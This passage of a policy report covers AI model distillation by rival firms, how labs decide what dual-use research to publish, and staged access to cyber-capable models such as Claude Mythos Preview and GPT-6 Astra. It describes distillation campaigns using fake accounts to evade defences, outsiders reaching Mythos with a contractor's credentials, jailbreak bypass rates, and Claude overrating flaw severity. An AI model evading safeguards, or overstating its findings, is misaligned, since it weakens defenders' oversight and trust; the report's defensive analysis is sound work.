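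This argument has considerable merit. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Anthropic faces lawsuits from music publishers who say it copied song lyrics without permission to train Claude, a practice it defends as fair use. In its June letter, Anthropic also complained of a "massive subsidy" to competitors, which is a commercial concern.

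However, Just Security, a US law and policy site, says the campaigns disclosed in February were adversarial because they used fake accounts and deliberately evaded defences. Stealing payment cards and passwords harms their owners, whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

Whether a model was copied fairly doesn't affect the risk of proliferation. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, a distilled copy without safeguards is equally dangerous whether it was made legally or illegally. A developer worried about proliferation should therefore care less about copying that transfers only harmless skills, such as a pleasant writing style, even when the developer loses customers as a result.

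### How much capability distillation transfers

The other objection is that distillation explains little of the progress made by rival developers. The agencies claim more than they have shown when they call distillation the "critical core" of model development at the six companies. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests is only evidence of how much the companies wanted the answers and doesn't measure how much their models improved.

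White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). "Appear" is apt because a distilled model may perform much like the original on familiar tests but fail on new problems.

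A rough calculation suggests that distillation cannot replace the training of a base model. If the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens each (an assumption), they would contain about 150 billion tokens. Going by the figures in the compression study, Alibaba trained even Qwen2-1.5B, the small model used in those experiments, on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The teacher's answers would be about 1.5 per cent of that. They are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, but Alibaba still had to build the base model.

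*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, another LessWrong post, describes experiments in which training on a different model's outputs also made the student, a Qwen model, worse, probably by disrupting its reasoning style. Further training towards its original style restored its performance, and training on another model's number sequences, which contain no reasoning to imitate, did less damage. A developer therefore needs skill to benefit from distillation, and more data will not automatically help.

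However, the accused companies kept returning after Anthropic banned their accounts, which strongly suggests that they benefited from using Claude. Some of the benefit came from ordinary use, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build research tools. Anthropic also says that its distillation research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

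Distillation probably helps most in the last stages of training, when a capable base model learns to reason through long tasks. That could matter a lot for dangerous abilities even if most of a rival's progress comes from its own chips and engineers. Measuring the effect would require training two copies of the same base model, one with a frontier model's answers and one with the best data its developer could produce alone, and then comparing them on new problems. *DistillGuard*, a study of defences against distillation, describes them as "fragmented and unevaluated". The same kind of comparison would show how much each defence reduces the gain from distillation. Anthropic could help by publishing the methods and results of its own experiments, except for details that would help a copier.

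## Deciding what research to publish

Much AI research, like Anthropic's distillation experiments, can help both defenders and attackers. Developers can use a paper on bypassing a model's safeguards to repair them, but until they do, anyone else can use it to misuse the model. Before publishing such a result, a laboratory should work out who could use it for harm or defence, and how soon others would find it anyway. It can then decide whether to share the result in full, later, in part, with selected people or not at all.

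### Who could use the result

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A paper gives attackers little if they already know its contents, would soon discover them, or lack the skill or equipment to apply them. Publication therefore mainly helps attackers who can apply the findings but would not soon have discovered them on their own.

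Publishing a paper helps defenders if it leads them to a countermeasure they can use. Suppose a laboratory develops a way to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. If it published the code, fraudsters who could never have invented the method could run it. Banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, but a grandfather who answers the phone has no similar protection. The laboratory might therefore warn the banks and publish what the method can do, but withhold the code.

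### How soon others would find it

Withholding a result only helps until somebody else finds it. A laboratory can estimate how long that will take from the number of teams working on the problem, how much of the necessary groundwork is already published, and the cost of its own discovery. AI is shortening that time. HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost of finding the attack at about $100,000 and says that the person directing the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

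If a researcher makes a discovery using an AI model, anyone with an equally capable model could probably make it too. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that is right, a year is a reasonable upper estimate of how long the discovery would stay exclusive. It could stay exclusive for longer if making it took luck or unusual skill in directing the model.

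News that a problem can be solved also helps others solve it. When Anthropic asked Claude for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude's first response was that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas. A competitor who knew that someone had succeeded would have had more reason to keep looking.

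### Choosing a form of sharing

| Form | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Attackers gain little, or already know | Nobody can take it back |
| Delayed publication | Defenders need a limited time to prepare | The result may leak, or others may find it first |
| Partial publication | The useful part makes sense without the harmful part | Readers may fill the gap, and reviewers cannot check it |
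| Selected people only | A few known defenders can act | Someone has to choose them, and any of them may talk |
| No publication | No defence exists and rediscovery is far off | Outsiders can neither correct errors nor prepare |

The choice between publishing a flaw immediately and telling defenders first often depends on timing. Suppose defenders need three months to install a fix, and others would take 12 months to find the flaw. Immediate publication leaves users exposed for up to three months. If the laboratory tells the defenders privately and publishes after the fix is installed, users are not exposed.

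Suppose a security flaw takes 60 months to fix because millions of machines need new software or hardware. If the flaw is kept secret but others find it after 12 months, attackers have 48 months to use it. A public warning without details might cut the time needed for the fix to 36 months, but also lead others to find the flaw after six months. Attackers would then have 30 months, so the warning is worth giving even though it helps them find the flaw. These numbers are invented, but they show why a slow fix calls for an early warning.

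The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know. If 40 people receive a draft and each has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally revealing something, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third.

### Nuclear fission

Scientists have tried most of these ways of restricting publication before. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold measurements that bore on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The plan failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, declined and published, and Szilard's own side then published too. The historian Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

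A second attempt in 1940 worked much better. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee under the US National Research Council, and journal editors agreed to send it sensitive papers before printing them. Authors kept their claim to a discovery because the journals recorded when each paper arrived and could print it after the war. The researchers also had a common enemy by then, and there were few important journals to persuade. Because of government funding and military secrecy, the arrangement was soon no longer purely voluntary.

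Secrecy about fission research probably had some effect on the German nuclear project. Enrico Fermi's team did not publish its finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured impure graphite, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and concentrated on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake held the project back. But secrecy could also be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American papers on fission had disappeared and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported this.

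### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the methods, and that selected scientists and health officials receive the rest.

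But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the details, and export and freedom-of-information laws made one hard to build. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference before the board gave its advice. Flu experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed itself and voted for publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within months, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier obtain an export licence.

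The review came too late, after both teams had finished the experiments and other people had seen the manuscripts. Flu researchers had more success with a year-long voluntary pause on such experiments, because a few dozen leading scientists could agree to it and experiments that had not been done had no results to leak. Laboratories that want to use partial publication should decide who may receive the withheld part before they have results.

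### Software flaws

Security researchers have the most routine method, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline for publication, often 90 days, which gives the maker time to write and distribute a fix. The deadline also stops the maker from ignoring the report, and the finder eventually gets public credit. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released fixes before the details became public, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

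Telling companies about a flaw before publishing it works less well when many companies have to prepare at once. Researchers reported the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre to chip makers in 2017, and the companies agreed to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system and guessed the reason, so the announcement came six days early. Advance notice also does little for people who never install updates.

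Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed too readily from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can fix it cheaply and send the fix to every user. Many misuses of AI exploit people or institutions, which nobody can change quickly. They also look at locks, pathogens and nuclear research, where defence is slower or harder. A weakness in a common lock may force owners to replace the hardware on each door. Vaccines take far longer than software updates, and knowing how a nuclear weapon works does not protect a city from one.

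They want the field to draw on several of these precedents and write its own rules, but they don't conclude that AI research should be secret. Some AI results are like software flaws. If a strange prompt defeats one company's filter, that company can repair the filter within days, so coordinated disclosure fits well. A cheap way to strip the safeguards from any open-weight model is different, because no developer can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

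### Publication norms in AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to write such rules in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work in their papers and to discuss them openly. It asked research managers to review those harms early in a project and commend people who point them out. It also asked conferences and journals to consider them in peer review and set up a separate process for the riskiest papers.

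The advice to start early addresses the main failure in the bird flu case. But the recommendations are voluntary, and they give more guidance on noticing a danger than on who may overrule an author who wants to publish.

Some machine learning conferences require authors to consider the impact of their work. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their research, and it moved to a checklist the next year. On the 2025 checklist, authors must state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but they may answer no and give a reason. ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement.

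These rules make authors think about misuse, which some would not otherwise do. But they can't keep much secret, because AI researchers usually post a paper online before or during the review. If a conference then rejects a dangerous paper, it withholds its approval, but the paper is already public. Only the author's employer or funder can reliably act before the first version appears.

### How the laboratories closed their research

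Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and competitors built their businesses on it. OpenAI began withholding work in 2019, when it delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model out of concern about misuse. It withheld much more in March 2023, when its GPT-4 report left out the model's size, architecture, training data, training methods and the computing power used. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

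In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and made researchers convince several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former employees said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use and findings that made its Gemini model look bad. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

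A commercial secret can slow proliferation just as effectively as one kept for safety. If a company hides a technique that halves the cost of training, a careless developer has to do without it. But a company acting for profit will decide what to hide based on how useful it would be to competitors. It may publish a dangerous result that has no commercial use, or withhold a harmless one that would embarrass the company.

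By 2026 the leading laboratories published much more about what their models could find than about how they had built them. With the HAWK and AES attacks, Anthropic released two papers, the record of Claude's reasoning at the decisive point of the AES work, and a set of test problems made with three universities. Outsiders could check the attacks, but most could not use the restricted model that had found them. They also learned about progress inside the companies mainly from people the companies let in. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic reports cryptography advances as CEO delays new AI model*, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

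### The lattice papers of November 2026

In its July post on HAWK and AES, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use. Two episodes that autumn were relevant to this question, and many people confused them with each other.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides information in mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

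The attack outperforms older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that it is much slower at the sizes in use. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (a 302-digit number) on a quantum computer would not break the smallest versions of the standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Nobody is publicly known to have a quantum computer that could run even the far less demanding known attacks on older encryption.

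Publishing in full was the right choice because nobody could use the attack for harm and the warning was useful to people who design and choose encryption. Both standards rely on lattices with extra structure for efficiency, and Anthropic said its long-term confidence in such lattices had fallen. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. Others would probably have made progress on the problem too, since independent reviewers expected improvements to the attack soon.

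Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November and also to the US government. It released versions of the main claims that a computer can check. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that such a check shows that a proof is correct but not what it means for security. To judge what the results meant for security, people relied on the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose weaknesses in encryption. They act in a personal capacity, though The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) notes that some have ties to the cryptocurrency industry. Several had seen the results beforehand. The group advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards and to combine schemes based on different mathematics.

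Alarming speculation spread in the two weeks between the drafts and the release. Scott Aaronson, a well-known quantum computing expert, wrote that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories held "bombshells" for cryptography. By 28 November people were claiming online that a laboratory had broken RSA, an older and very widely used encryption method, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) stresses that the papers had nothing to do with RSA.

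The next day an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website. He then said that it wasn't an announcement, but by midday the post had more than 1.9 million views. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's paper, posted a hash of its title (a code computed from the text), presumably to prove later that he had known it. Anyone can check a guess at the title by computing its hash and comparing the two. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that somebody recovered the title by the following morning.

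Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why it was left to people like him to reassure the public. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the laboratories' silence "a clown show". Anthropic could have said early on, without helping attackers, that its forthcoming papers did not threaten systems in use. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* recommends short, dated statements of what is known, what has to stay confidential and what people should do. A laboratory should write such a statement before it sends out the first draft of a paper, so that it can publish the statement as soon as rumours start.

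### The findings behind the warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing new discoveries by AI companies. A US official, who would not name the companies, said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Mowshowitz, citing press reports, attributes the undisclosed findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

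It is not publicly clear what they found. Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC report, based on one unnamed person, that the findings sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, the mathematics behind most secure web connections. NBC's source said RSA was unaffected, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA was affected too. The NSA and two other US bodies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

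Confusing the two episodes leads to bad decisions. The lattice papers were about the new standards, while the December warning was a call to switch from older methods to those standards. Someone who thought Anthropic had broken the new standards might keep using the older methods that the warning was about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to explain that the new standards were still considered safe.

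If the reports about elliptic curves are right, full publication would have been reckless, because attackers could use the details at once, while replacing encryption takes years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 to change the signatures, and until 2035 for other systems. Complete silence would also have been wrong, because others might find the weakness long before those deadlines. The companies told the government and at least some of the firms that could act, and the public got a warning without the details. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reports that Prince said his company had been briefed on something important but "we can't give you all the details yet".

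The warning still helped anyone who wanted to find the weakness. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the wording of the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The next day Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from one of them. Defenders cannot replace a weak method without revealing which one it is, so they can keep the details of the weakness secret only for a limited time.

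Secrecy also can't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored, hoping to read them later. The laboratories now hold secrets that intelligence services would badly want. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that thieves might steal a new way of breaking encryption from the company that found it. Such a finding may fit on a few pages, so limiting outgoing data does almost nothing to protect it, and it needs the strictest rules about who may know it.

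Another drawback of telling a government first is that an intelligence agency may want to use a weakness instead of having it repaired. Reuters' *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products* (2020) reports that the NSA has long sought hidden access to commercial products, and that the equipment maker Juniper told Congress another government had taken over a mechanism the NSA first created. The NSA did warn people publicly in December 2026, which is good evidence that it did not simply keep the findings for its own use. A laboratory can lower this risk by also telling a few independent experts and a body that only defends systems, and by setting a date when everyone will reconsider publication.

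### What withholding costs

When a company keeps a finding secret, only the few people it briefs can check it for errors, and checking can be slow. Claude found its attack on weakened AES in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was right. If the people briefed on a secret finding miss an error, a government may order expensive changes because of that error.

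Failed attacks are informative too. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to publish which encryption schemes their models tried and failed to break, and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. Without that information, he argues, people may abandon sound encryption because of rumours. Publishing failures saves attackers some effort, but it helps everyone decide which encryption to trust.

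Withholding research can also slow work on making AI safe, because other teams have to repeat the research or go without it. The useful and harmful parts of a result are often hard to separate. For example, training models on human judgements of their answers, a method published in 2017, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial products. Keeping it secret might have slowed the race between companies, but it would also have left many developers without a basic tool for making models follow instructions. The case for publishing is much stronger for a result that mainly helps developers control models they already have than for a method that makes training cheaper.

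Shevlane and Dafoe also value openness because it lets outsiders check on the laboratories. If a company can withhold any result by calling it dangerous, it can hide embarrassing results. Governments can also hide such results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems at an event run under a programme of NIST, the US standards agency, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the resulting report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST could have told the developers about the flaws, waited for repairs and then published the report, as software researchers routinely do.

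A laboratory can make such misuse harder by writing down what harm it expects from publication, who could cause it and when the decision will be reviewed. Someone who doesn't answer to the product or press teams should make the decision, and at least one outsider should see the withheld result. Legislators are suitable outsiders for findings that affect a whole country. Hours before the lattice papers appeared, two members of the US House of Representatives asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and the responsible agencies. Such a briefing would let elected officials question the reasons for secrecy without making the details public.

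## Giving selected users access first

A laboratory can give a few defenders access to a model before everyone else, much as it can brief them first on a dangerous finding. In a staged release, the laboratory widens access in steps, with a check before each one. Early access gives defenders time to repair software that attackers could later use the model to attack.

### From internal use to published weights

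Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access that developers can choose from: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through the cloud or an API (a connection for customers' own programs), downloadable, and fully open. More openness gives the developer less power but makes misuse harder to control. For a model with dangerous abilities, it helps to distinguish the stages of release by who may use the model.

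| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Its own staff | Everything, though staff can misuse the model too |
| Named partners | Organisations it chooses | Who joins, what they may do and when access ends |
| Vetted professionals | Anyone who passes its test | The same, but it knows each user less well |
| Public service | Any customer | Safeguards, monitoring and bans |
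| Published weights | Anyone | Almost nothing |

The three middle stages are forms of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines this as controlled, arm's-length use of a model instead of open distribution. The developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. This is easiest when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Meta chose who could have LLaMA but gave them the weights, so it lost control of the model as soon as someone posted a copy.

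### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It withheld the larger ones because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

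Between steps, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report, gives "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for going ahead. Critics said the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and academics could not check its claims without the full model. In August two computer scientists from Brown University trained and released a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing, so people could get a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

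OpenAI's check for misuse was also weak, because the company could not see what people did with weights they had downloaded. It widened access by releasing bigger models rather than admitting more users, and it could not reverse any of these steps. The releases of 2026 avoided both problems by keeping the weights on servers run by the developers or their cloud partners.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

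On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

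In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The test for admission, given in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

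The named-partner stage lasted between four and six months. On 21 August Anthropic put the successor model, Mythos 5, into a tool that companies use to scan their own code. On 6 October it opened a newer version to anyone who passed its vetting. In June Anthropic had expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so it used up much of the expected head start before most defenders could apply for access.

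### What the defenders fixed

Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and its early-access partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

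These figures make the programme look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part, while companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may have quietly patched their own products. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) also reports that only 9.8 per cent of findings, or about 2,560, had reached a maintainer by September. The 202 fixes recorded by then were 8 per cent of the findings that maintainers had received. The count of 202 is itself doubtful, because Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421.

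But Garrity also found that Claude overrated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Some participants reported a much larger total of 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, but this figure is hard to interpret. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic did not publish how severe the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Months earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

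Early access seems to have helped most where an organisation owned the code and employed people to fix it. Volunteer maintainers needed more people to help with repairs, but only $4 million of Anthropic's launch commitments was cash for open-source security. A $35 million fund for open-source projects in August again consisted of usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A developer that plans a head start for defenders should pay for repairs as well as the search for flaws.

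### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

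The account comes from one unnamed person, though Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

No public account suggests that the group had the weights, so Anthropic could still end its access. But the group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, and Anthropic's statement that it was looking into "a report" suggests that it had not noticed. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the leak came through a firm that tested models. Anthropic therefore has to trust everyone who can log in at a partner, a tester or one of their suppliers, and there can be many times more of these people than there are partners.

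Before giving more users access, a developer should know every user's name, tie each login to one person and device, and set up alerts for use from unfamiliar places. It can test these measures by asking someone to log in with a borrowed contractor account and timing how long the security team takes to notice.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to vetted organisations and then to paying customers. The public version reviews and patches code but refuses requests such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model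 Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI gave its strongest cyber features to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune reports that these included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't count what the testers fixed, and they have even less evidence that defenders benefited than they have for Glasswing.

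OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, which has a Blue tier for most security teams and a Red tier for advanced work. By the end of November it had only partly done so. Astra refused fewer requests from Blue users only if their organisation also had approval for Red, according to OpenAI's help page, and individuals could not apply for Red. For a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, even Blue users in those organisations needed Red switched on.

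### Vetting the users

Anthropic publishes more of its test for admission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
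| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations give their registration details. A red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. It must confirm that someone with authority approves each test. The US government helps review applications for the top tier.

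The security rules address some of the weaknesses behind the April breach. Users must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. But applicants only attest that they meet these rules, so a careless contractor might sign without checking.

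Tests by both companies found that the tiers for test attacks allow far more than the defensive tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced cyber requests for ordinary users and 2 per cent under Daybreak Blue, while the specialised model available under Red completed 95 per cent (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). Anthropic's lowest tier blocked 46 of 50 offensive attempts at some point, and its Red Team tier blocked none, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad*. A vetting mistake therefore matters far more when granting access to a test-attack tier than to a defensive one, and developers should spend most of their checking on applicants for test-attack access.

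### When to widen access

Before each stage of access begins, a developer should write down what would justify moving to the next. OpenAI said it would widen access to Astra's cyber features once it was confident of "the right calibration", a condition no outsider can check.

Before a developer gives the next group access, its safeguards for that group should have survived an attack by outside testers with a fixed budget and deadline. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in company tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so the filters and monitoring around it have to catch those. The developer should also have shown that it can find and remove anyone in the current group who misuses the model. A lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none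 occurred if nobody has tested the monitoring.

Progress by defenders should count in repairs that users have installed. If repairs have stalled, more waiting achieves little, and the developer should admit or pay more people who can write patches. (The 15 fixes in two months may partly reflect slow record-keeping, because Anthropic updates its ledger in bulk.)

The developer should repeat the availability test before each stage, because restrictions mostly inconvenience honest users once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability. If a competitor is about to release such a model without safeguards, defenders need access quickly, even if they are vetted less thoroughly. The developer also needs conditions for moving back a stage, such as taking more than a day to find a leaked account.

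### Developers choosing the winners

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI also hope to make money from defenders, so they have a reason to favour large customers. OpenAI says a purchase does not guarantee access, but it decides each case itself.

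Published criteria help, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. But Anthropic picked the Glasswing members before these criteria existed, and moved them into the top tier without a new review for current models. Users who depend on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users, so that auditors would not fear losing access over unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. Such a board would be slower and would need protection against lobbying, but it could hear appeals.

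### Small defenders and poorer countries

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American organisations, and a small hospital could not apply until October. Defense Access now covers regional hospitals, small security firms and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws. Some applicants will still fail for reasons they cannot change, because Anthropic considers their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. This may rule out honest defenders in some countries.

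People without access benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses, such as a browser, but they get no help with old machines that no longer receive updates or with software written only for them. Vetted security firms can provide some of this help. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the firm's staff run the model on a customer's systems, and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Developers could subsidise these services in poorer countries and reserve places for national cybersecurity agencies there. Defenders should apply before they need help, because even a two-day wait is too long during a break-in.

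### The power of those who have access

Structured access limits the number of copies, but every admitted user still gains the model's abilities. A government agency that uses a model to defend networks may also use it for attacks, and an admitted company could distil some of the model's skills into another model. A user who later loses access still knows about the flaws they have already found. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's first Astra testers, by contrast, included the US government, and there is no public account of what the government may do with the model.

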